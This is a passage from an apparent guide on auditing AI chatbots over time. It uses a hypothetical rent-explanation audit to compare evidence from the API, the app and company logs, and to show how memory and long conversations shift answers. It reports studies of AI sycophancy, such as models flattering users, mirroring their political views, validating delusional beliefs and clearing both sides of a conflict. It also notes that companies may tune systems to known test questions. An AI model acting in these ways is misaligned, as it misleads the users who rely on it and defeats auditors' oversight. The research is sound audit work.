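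The company being audited can see every question in a panel, because the questions pass through its servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. It also suggests adding canary data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the panel. An outsider who tests a public chatbot usually has no such promise and has to replace questions instead. For the housing audit, the auditor could publish 20 of the 60 questions at the start and hold back 40 similar ones. If answers to the published questions then become more balanced and answers to the others do not, the company may be tuning its system to the test.

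## Where to collect the answers: programming interface, app or company logs

The housing auditor can collect answers through the programming interface (API), in the app that tenants use, or from conversations that users donate. Someone inside the company can also analyse its logs. A change can show up in one of these places but not another, so the choice affects what the audit can claim.

### The same question through the API and in the app

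The API is the cheapest way to collect answers, and anyone with a developer account can use it. The auditor writes the system prompt, decides whether the model may search the web, and can often request a fixed version of the model. But tenants use the app, which adds instructions, filters, tools and memory that a plain API request leaves out.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how much the access mode affects flattery. They collected 57,000 answers from four chatbots to accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They looked for four behaviours: affirming the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's version of events, and telling both sides of the same conflict, when each asks in turn, that they were not in the wrong.

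| System | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's reversal comes from the fourth behaviour, clearing both sides. It did this in 82.3 percent of conflicts through the API and 43.0 percent in the app.

Standard tests also give different results through the API and the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. The researchers sent each request to the API and the app within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two could not explain a difference. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and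 the app's answers varied more from run to run. On the test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but lower in the app.

Adding the app's system prompt to the API requests barely narrowed the accuracy gap when Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested it with copies of the prompts that circulate online. The API's answers became about as variable as the app's, but the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and the reasoning settings did not close it either. The copies may have been out of date, and the companies may run a slightly different model in the app, which no outsider can check.

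For the rent audit, it matters whether the answers differ in content or only in style. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT's app and to the API, three times each. With GPT-5.3, the app's answers were longer (377 words against 268) and far more likely to contain emojis. The medical content differed much less. On average, two answers from the same source shared 65.3 percent of their added clinical concepts, while an answer from the app and one from the API shared 61.5 percent. Most of the difference in content was therefore random variation.

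That is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who counts causes of high rents, but the content of answers can differ more between the API and the web. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far systems endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.3 through the API and 35.9 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

### Why the gap does not cancel out

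An auditor measuring change over time could ignore the gap between the app and the API if the app always scored a fixed amount higher. The gap would then cancel out in a comparison of two waves, just as a misplaced zero on the slant scale does.

The gap isn't fixed, however. Pu and colleagues counted answers that invited the user to continue, for example by asking for more information.

| Place | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | Difference in points |
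|---|---|---|---|
| API | 70.7% | 98.7% | +28.0 |
| App | 98.0% | 67.3% | −30.7 |

An auditor who tracked the change of model through the API would have reported a large rise, while users of the app saw a large fall. The new model may not be the only cause, because GPT-5.4 also ran with web search and longer reasoning.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found a similar reversal in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat more in the app. OpenAI describes the two API identifiers the study tested as meant for evaluating the chat models, so even an identifier made for that purpose may not reliably show how the app behaves.

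### What it takes to audit the app

Collecting answers in the app is slow. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants copied messages back and forth by hand for 28 of the conversations, or 560 turns. Klem and Peters wrote a program that operates the chat page in a browser, and used it to collect 36,000 of their answers. Both they and Wang, Baumann and colleagues have released their programs.

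Automation also has limits. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent no more than 150 requests in three hours, and paused for two hours whenever they hit a company's rate limit. At that pace, a wave of 1,500 answers takes at least 30 hours. They also needed eleven paid accounts. A company's terms of service may forbid automated browsing, its bot defences may block it, and a page redesign can break the program halfway through a wave.

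The company also decides which systems remain in the app. When Pu and colleagues returned in August 2026 to test ChatGPT Health, a version of the app for medical questions, users could no longer select GPT-5.4, so the comparison excluded it. The researchers selected the Health mode for all 50 questions, but it switched on for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health.

Answers from a new account with no history may still differ from those a tenant would get in their own account. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people ask ChatGPT or Gemini set questions from their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the systems named Tesla in 35 percent of these answers, compared with 93 percent through the API (see "Following answers through a conversation and across a user's history").

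For most outsiders, the practical choice is to use both the API and the app. In every wave, the auditor can put the full panel to the API and ask each of the 60 questions five times in the app (300 answers, about six hours). If both sets of answers shift together, the API figures are a fair guide to what users see. If only the app's answers shift, the company has probably changed something around the model. Three hundred answers can reveal only a large shift, so an auditor who cares mainly about the app should use the full panel there and the smaller sample on the API.

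### Conversations that users donate

People who volunteer their chat histories give the auditor real users' questions and the answers they received, including any effects of memory. Histories also cover earlier periods, so dated conversations about rent from last winter can partly make up for answers that no auditor collected at the time. But each tenant asked something slightly different, so the auditor cannot compare answers to a fixed set of questions over time.

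The larger problem is that people who donate their conversations may not be typical users. The best evidence comes from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which compared two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude app. Coding made up 15 to 25 percent of conversations in all three. But WildChat contained many requests for prompts for image generators, and LMSYS contained more attempts to test the model's abilities and limits. Volunteers who send in their histories may differ from other users in other ways, and they can leave out conversations that embarrass them.

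Donated conversations are therefore more useful as a source of questions than as a measure of how often something happens. The recorded answers also go out of date quickly, but the auditor can send the old questions to a current system.

### How a company can analyse logs that nobody reads

Only the company's own records cover all its users, with their real questions, settings and histories. They also contain medical worries, legal troubles and other people's names. A company that wanted to know how its chatbot explains high rents could proceed like this:

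1. A program draws a sample of conversations and removes names, addresses and other identifying details.
2. A language model reads each conversation and fills in a form. Some entries come from a fixed codebook, such as the main cause the answer gives. Another is a short summary that leaves out anything private.
3. A program counts the fixed entries.
4. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then sorts nearby lists into groups.
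5. The program deletes every group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
6. A language model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check removes any description that gives away private information.
7. The analyst sees the counts and the descriptions, and never opens a conversation.

Steps 2 and 3 are enough for a longitudinal audit with fixed variables. The later steps are for finding patterns nobody thought to look for.

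### OpenAI's study of names

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed published example of the counting approach. It examines whether ChatGPT answers people differently based on their names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, usually because the memory feature had stored it.

They took 1.1 million different opening messages from paying users' English-language chats from late 2023 to 9 January 2024, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a story or a cover letter. They sent each message to the model again under invented names, such as Ashley or Anthony. They compared these new answers rather than the ones users had originally received, because men and women may ask for different things. This is the paired-application test for hiring discrimination, applied to a chatbot instead of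 an employer.

A second model, GPT-4o, then read the pairs. At first it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did so after the researchers swapped the names. So they hid the names and asked the model whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would have to go to whom.

Chance alone produces some pairs that look like stereotypes. One message asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose women and men each get engineering projects half the time and education projects otherwise. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering (the forward rate), and in another quarter the reverse will happen (the reverse rate). Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the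 forward rate, which here leaves zero. If women got engineering 40 percent of the time and men 60 percent, the forward rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the reverse rate 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The net rate would be 0.20, which equals the gap between 40 and 60 percent.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model. Rates were highest for story requests, at above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo (the oldest model in the study) and below 1 percent for the others. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. In the four models that the study compared before and after the last stage of training, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

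People never saw the private chats, so Eloundou and colleagues tested the judge model on messages from two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS. Crowd workers rated the same pairs of answers as the model, and the researchers compared their average ratings with the model's.

| What the model and the people judged | Correlation | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
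| Harmful stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.76 | 74.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Which answer is more technical | 0.67 | 76.0% |
| Which answer is simpler | 0.48 | 58.0% |

The gender result deserves a good deal of confidence, although it rests on only 50 pairs. The result for Hispanic names deserves very little, as does the finding that answers to women used simpler language in 52.1 percent of comparisons (50 percent would mean no difference). The judge and the people agreed poorly about what counts as simple, and the study calls such findings a proof of concept.

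The design also can't detect bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about, because it replays the same message under two names. The study covered only opening messages in English.

### Clio and the study of disempowerment

Anthropic's Clio is the system behind steps 4 to 6 above. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. It put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can distinguish subjects as different as coding and cooking, but much weaker evidence that such a system could distinguish two framings of high rents.

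Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic found the network through Clio and banned it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations in the Claude app from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, then Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

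Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Typically, the AI kept validating a belief the user already held, such as being the target of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 percent of those on software. An outsider with 1,500 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find about one severe case of distorted reality, so researchers need logs to study problems this rare.

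The validation is weaker than it first sounds. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale, someone who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". The screening model also filtered out slightly over a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

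To look for a trend, they also used more than 500,000 conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

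The increase does not show that Claude became more disempowering. People who rate answers are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed (see "Finding the cause of a change"). Users may also have become more willing to confide in the system. A shift towards the riskiest subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the increase also occurred within those subjects. It built up over several months, so a new model is unlikely to be the only cause. Sharma and colleagues do not identify the cause, and they have no trend for ordinary conversations.

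A company could avoid this problem by scoring a random sample every month and keeping the totals after it deletes the conversations. But nobody could then rescore the earlier months if the codebook turned out to have a gap.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider can check the method of these studies more easily than the results. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same analysis and researchers could try it on WildChat. Two of the study's four researchers also work outside Anthropic. Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions that gave ChatGPT a user's profile, so that anyone could repeat the name test through the API with their own questions. But the API version covers only names that users enter in their settings. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from the memory feature, which the API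 cannot fully reproduce.

Nobody outside the company can check how it drew the sample, which conversations it excluded, or how accurate the judge model was on private chats, which may differ from the public ones used to validate it. Both Anthropic studies, for instance, leave out business customers. Outsiders also can't know whether the company ran other analyses and chose not to publish them. These reports are the best available evidence about ordinary use, but when a company reports no drift in its own product, readers have to take much of that on trust.

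Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of consumer health AI offer an API that reproduces what consumers get. A similar API would solve most of the housing auditor's problems. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies for anonymised or artificial user profiles for simulating real accounts. Wang, Baumann and colleagues note that the data social media platforms supply to researchers may not match what users see, so access on a company's terms would still need checking. An auditor with such an API should also collect a small sample from the public app for comparison.

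### The privacy objection

Users who confide in a chatbot may not expect a company to mine the conversation, even automatically, and a description of a group could expose someone in it. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee against such exposure. One such guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can alter the published result, but it is hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

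Clio's safeguards have some evident weaknesses. A minimum group size protects a tenant only if the other members are real people, and one person can open many accounts to fill the group. The other safeguards depend on language models following an instruction to leave out private details.

Tamkin and colleagues respond to the general objection by saying that no single layer has to be perfect. When they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, their check found no private information in the final groups. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, since a company that doesn't look at its logs will miss coordinated abuse, and one that employs people to read them exposes far more private information. This argument is persuasive. The test is less so, because it used ordinary conversations and doesn't show what someone trying to defeat the system could achieve.

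An audit of fixed variables can largely avoid the problem, because it needs only counts. If each user contributes one answer, adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to each published count is enough for differential privacy at a common setting (ε = 1). In a sample of 10,000 answers about rents, the noise would change each share by at most a small fraction of a percentage point. The company would still have to let a model read the conversations, so the noise protects users only from the report's readers, not from the company.

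### Which place for which question

| Audit question | Where to collect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed how it explains high rents? | API, with a fixed system prompt and no search | Leaves out what the app adds |
| What does a new user of the app read this month? | App, with fresh accounts | Slow, and the terms of service may forbid automation |
| Did the change come from the model or from the app around it? | API and app, on the same days | The API may run a different version of the model |
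| Do tenants with long chat histories get different answers? | Participants' own accounts | Few questions per person |
| What do tenants ask about rents? | Company logs, or donated conversations | Outsiders can't check logs, and donors are not typical |
| What did the chatbot answer before the audit began? | Donated histories, or logs the company still holds | No fixed panel of questions |
| Does the user's name affect the answer? | Logged questions replayed under different names, or the API with a written profile | Misses differences in how people write |
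| How common is a rare, harmful kind of conversation? | Company logs | Depends on a judge model and on trust in the company |

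## Following answers through a conversation and across a user's history

Most of the audits described so far put a question in a new conversation and record the first answer. A real tenant may have complained about her landlord for ten messages before she asks why rents have gone up, and the app may remember that she joined a tenants' union in May. Either can change the answer, and an audit made up of isolated questions won't detect the change.

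### How answers shift within a conversation

Whenever the tenant sends a message, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. A sympathetic reply at turn 2 becomes part of the input at turn 3, so agreement can build on itself. Each reply might be only slightly more sympathetic than the last, and a reviewer who read only one of them would pass it.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored how much each turn in a long conversation agreed with the turn before. The average agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in turns 18 to 20, while the weight of rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

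The position an assistant takes can also depend on whether the user asks for its opinion or argues with it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were undecided. These simulated users discussed 38 topics with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese, for five turns each. In one version the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in the other the user argued without ever asking. An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if its final position followed whichever side the user took. The median rate of sycophancy was 50 percent when users asked and 79 percent when they argued. Most assistants that seemed to have opinions of their own under direct questioning ended up mirroring the user in an argument.

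### What memory adds

A memory system, as *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes it, extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user comes back, and inserts them into the model's input. The tenant's complaints might become the note "in a dispute with her landlord", which the system then adds to her question about rents three weeks later. She probably never asked it to save that note. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had made 95 percent of them without a command from the user.

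A company can also change any of these steps. If it starts storing more notes about people's opinions, answers to long-standing users may drift while answers to new accounts stay the same.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how real user histories affect sycophancy. They had 38 American college students use a study chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 queries each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's history. Reddit users had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong in all ten, so an answer that found no fault with that person counted as sycophantic. Without history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30 percent of the time. Adding the student's full conversations raised this by 12 percentage points, and adding a short memory profile distilled from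 them raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4 the increases were 2 and 33 points, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may account for much of its larger effect. Some models also became more agreeable when the added text had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 15 points, so an auditor who compares a long history with an empty one may partly be measuring the effect of length.

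*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) used a placebo to test how memory affects a model's answers. Hagar built a research framework, TRACE, on an open-source agent program in which he could change one component at a time. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. Each question always came with the same ten search results, and only a short memory varied. The placebo memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", had no detectable effect.

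A memory that the user liked a particular publisher raised its chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted them to the left, but the shift was smaller and not significant, perhaps because the citations already leaned left. When the memory expressed distrust of mainstream media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article with false or conspiratorial claims in 54 percent of answers, up from 24 percent. The OpenAI models never cited one. These results show that a remembered sentence can change which sources a model cites, but Hagar did not try to reproduce any commercial product, so they don't establish how ChatGPT's own memory affects its citations.

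### The Princeton field audit

To find that out, researchers have to use people's own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project did this in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit from Princeton University. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts and recorded the replies.

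The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. One asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

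Asking twice in each setting is what makes the result interpretable, since two answers from the same account differ even when nothing has changed. The project therefore took the average gap in slant between answers from different settings and subtracted the gap between answers from the same setting. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the scores with memory on and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the scores with memory off, the memory effect for one question is

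$$M=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j}|P_i-T_j|-\frac{1}{2}\left(|P_1-P_2|+|T_1-T_2|\right).$$

Suppose one person's answers score +1 and +1 with memory on, and −1 and 0 with it off. The four gaps between settings are 2, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The gaps within the settings are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the memory effect is 1 point. (The project's written summary subtracts only the gap between the two memory-off answers. The versions would differ if memory made answers more variable as well as shifting them.)

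On average, answers from different settings differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than answers from the same setting. This figure ignores direction. When the researchers took direction into account, they found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. The evidence is stronger for the overall difference (p < 0.001) than for the shift towards the participant's party (p < 0.05).

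The judges counted only two outright recommendations of a candidate among the 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory makes recommendations more common. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and it changed most on questions about news. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, an item for Nieman Lab, Tameez (2026) quotes them as saying that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

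The project describes its analysis as preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The measured effect may also be an underestimate, because turning memory off does not make the user anonymous. According to the project, the model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. People who agree to install a research extension may differ from other users, and four days of data is too little to show whether the effect grows as memories accumulate.

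### Slants that cancel in the average

If memory moves answers towards each user's own side, the overall average may not change. Suppose an auditor scores the rent answers for slant, giving positive scores to those that favour rent control, and gets these hypothetical averages from equal numbers of supporters and opponents.

| Average slant | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Users who favour rent control | +0.1 | +0.5 |
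| Users who oppose rent control | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Memory moved each group by 0.4 points towards the view they already held. The average over all users is +0.1 in both columns, so an auditor who looked only at the average would report that memory had no effect.

The auditor can recover the effect by reversing the sign of the change for opponents before averaging, so that a positive number always means a shift towards the user's own side. With equal groups, this takes no more answers than estimating the ordinary average, but the auditor has to learn each user's view without telling the chatbot.

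The cancellation is exact only when the groups are the same size. If 70 percent of users favoured rent control, the memory-on average would be 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.26, and the chatbot would appear to lean towards rent control. The overall average can also hide changes between waves. The distance between the two groups' answers could grow from 0.2 points in March to 0.8 in September while the overall average stayed at +0.1. A longitudinal audit therefore needs to report that distance in every wave.

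### An audit of whom a system answers

Averages can also hide which users get an answer at all. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) tested for this using 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

In the abortion conversations, the scripted user spends seven turns on small talk and on stating a view, which ranges from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asks, "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. Next the user asks the system to guess the user's politics on a scale from 0 to 10. Finally the user raises gun control for the first time and again presses twice. In a comparison group, the user asks about abortion without having revealed anything.

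Timoneda recorded separately whether an answer took a position and which position it took. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. Two judge models, which agreed 94 percent of the time, scored the remaining answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Takes a position: strong conservatives | Takes a position: strong liberals | Average position: strong conservatives | Average position: strong liberals |
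|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | mixed | too few answers |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | none | none |

An audit that scored refusals as 5, the midpoint, would put both Claude and Gemma close to the centre. Gemma would score there because it refused everyone, but Claude answered strong conservatives seven times as often as strong liberals.

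Asking only isolated questions would have missed nearly all of this. When a user who had revealed nothing asked about abortion, five of the six systems refused at least 98 percent of the time. Pressing for an answer made a large difference on some topics. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19 percent of its first answers, 95 percent after being pressed once, and 97 percent after being pressed twice.

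Some systems also expressed positions on abortion before users asked them directly. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the systems' replies to users' own statements about abortion. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. It later refused to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions.

Every system accommodated the user on pizza, so the restraint on abortion does not come from an inability to adapt. On climate change, four systems gave skeptics and non-skeptics nearly the same answer, while Gemma refused to answer skeptics about half the time. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's answers averaged 6.8 for strong skeptics and 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who showed some sympathy for it.

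The gun-control question tests for spillover, which is when a user's view on one subject affects the answers they get about another. Only Grok showed it. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.1 for users strongly opposed to abortion and 4.5 for users strongly in favour of legal abortion. The size of this effect depends on the judge, because many answers were a bare "Yes" or "No", and the effect is not significant with Claude's scores alone. But the pattern also appears in the unscored answers. Among the answers in which Grok took a position, 35 percent of those given to strong opponents of abortion were a plain "Yes" to free access to guns, and it never gave that answer to a supporter of legal abortion. The question came just after the system had guessed the user's politics, which made spillover more likely than in ordinary use.

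### Two releases of Grok

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July, which let him compare the two releases. He tested each release in 50 conversations for each of five kinds of user, with three answers per conversation.

| User | Grok 3 takes a position | Average position | Grok 4.3 takes a position | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
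| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

With refusals scored as 5, the overall average barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72. Among answers that took a position, the scores of those given to strong liberals fell by almost five points. Grok also refused to answer conservatives much less often.

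Timoneda concludes that the new release stopped accommodating liberals and kept accommodating conservatives. The finding about liberals is well supported, but the one about conservatives is less clear, because answers to moderate conservatives moved towards the centre and Grok 3 took a position with strong conservatives only twice. The February conversations were also an archive outside the preregistered plan, and a single judge scored both sets. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the February conversations, and the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved them.

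### Scripted, simulated or real users

Scripted users send the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. This makes waves easy to compare, and the auditor can assign political views at random, as Timoneda did. But a scripted tenant might thank the chatbot for sympathy it never expressed, and a conversation that doesn't quite make sense may get unusual answers.

Simulated users, played by a language model, can respond to what the chatbot writes, but they differ from real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave all their information at the start and seldom objected when the system made a mistake. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with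 one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably make better simulators.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favorable result, that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The two results are compatible if a simulator is good enough to rank systems but its simulated tenants are too agreeable to show how often a chatbot gives in to an angry one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) adds that simulated conversations can each look realistic while the whole set differs from real ones. This kind of audit exists to find such patterns, which single conversations don't reveal. A longitudinal audit also has to keep the simulator fixed, because if the simulator's model changes between waves, auditors can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the chatbot or from the simulated tenants.

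Giving the model a written profile of a user takes even less work, but it can exaggerate the effect of personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared simulated users with their participants' own accounts and found that recommendations based on profiles tended to vary even more than those from the real accounts.

Studies with real users can draw on their actual histories, but participants get tired. Wang, Ho and Koyejo kept their survey to 13 prompts because more people dropped out of longer ones. Participants also change over the course of a study. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third group's had no personal information. Several changes over the five days, including how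 close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to the chatbot's memory.

### Turn, conversation or person

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one observation. Scoring every turn shows when a shift begins, but turns in the same conversation are not independent. If the three answers in each conversation have a correlation of 0.6, then 150 answers from 50 conversations provide only about as much information as 68 independent answers (150/(1 + 0.6 × 2)). Accounting for this dependence raised the p-value for Grok's gun-control result from 0.001 to 0.022.

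Scoring only the last turn avoids the problem but misses whatever the chatbot conveyed earlier, such as DeepSeek's replies before the abortion question. With a single score for the whole conversation, a chatbot that starts out balanced and ends up one-sided can get the same score as one that leans mildly throughout. The best compromise is probably to score every turn and treat each conversation as the unit of statistical analysis.

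For questions about memory, the unit of analysis should be the person, because everything in an account shares one history. The students' 38 histories therefore give a sample of 38, however many answers a model generates from each.

### Branching from a common start

Asking about rents at turn 2 affects everything that comes after, so an auditor can't track how the answer develops by repeating the question every few turns. Instead, the auditor can branch the conversation by saving it, making copies that stop after turns 2, 4, 6 and 8, and asking the rent question once at the end of each copy. This is easy through the API, because the auditor's program already sends the whole conversation with every request.

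Branches can also isolate the effect of a single message. In Timoneda's design, a second branch without the request to guess the user's politics would have shown whether that request caused the spillover to gun control.

All the branches share any peculiarity of the conversation they start from, so forty starting conversations with five answers per branch are much better than one with 200. In a longitudinal audit, the auditor must also choose whether to reuse the chatbot's saved replies. If September's system receives March's replies, both systems are tested on the same conversation, but September's system might never have written those replies. If the auditor sends only the user's messages and lets the system write new replies, the result is closer to what users see, but small early differences can grow. Jain and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because GPT 4.1 Mini had written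 the replies in every history they gave to the other models. Running both methods on a small sample is worthwhile.

### Resetting memory

If an account's memory retains Monday's test questions, they can influence Tuesday's answers. Hagar prevented this by starting every trial in a fresh session with a memory that the model could not alter. In a commercial app, the auditor can use new accounts, or delete the test conversations and check that no notes remain. Sending the memory-on and memory-off questions in random order also helps, because any leftover influence then affects both settings.

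An auditor who wants to measure how answers change as memories build up can't reset every account, because that would remove the effect. The auditor needs some accounts that keep everything and others that go through the same sessions but are reset each time. The difference between the two groups' answers in week 8, minus the difference in week 1, estimates the effect of accumulation.

### Consent and redaction

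Real conversation histories contain private information, and users can consent to share only their own. A tenant's conversation, for example, may name her landlord or describe a neighbour's illness. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed all participants and let them request permanent deletion of their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used ChatGPT data that users donated. In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. A program removed further sensitive details.

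These protections can bias the result, because memory has had the most effect on the most personal passages. If participants hide more text in the memory-on answers, the audit will underestimate the difference memory makes. This hardly mattered in the students' study, where six people together removed only 14 of more than 3,000 queries. An auditor should report how much text participants removed in each setting. People who know that researchers will read their conversations may also avoid certain subjects during the study, and counting redactions won't detect this.

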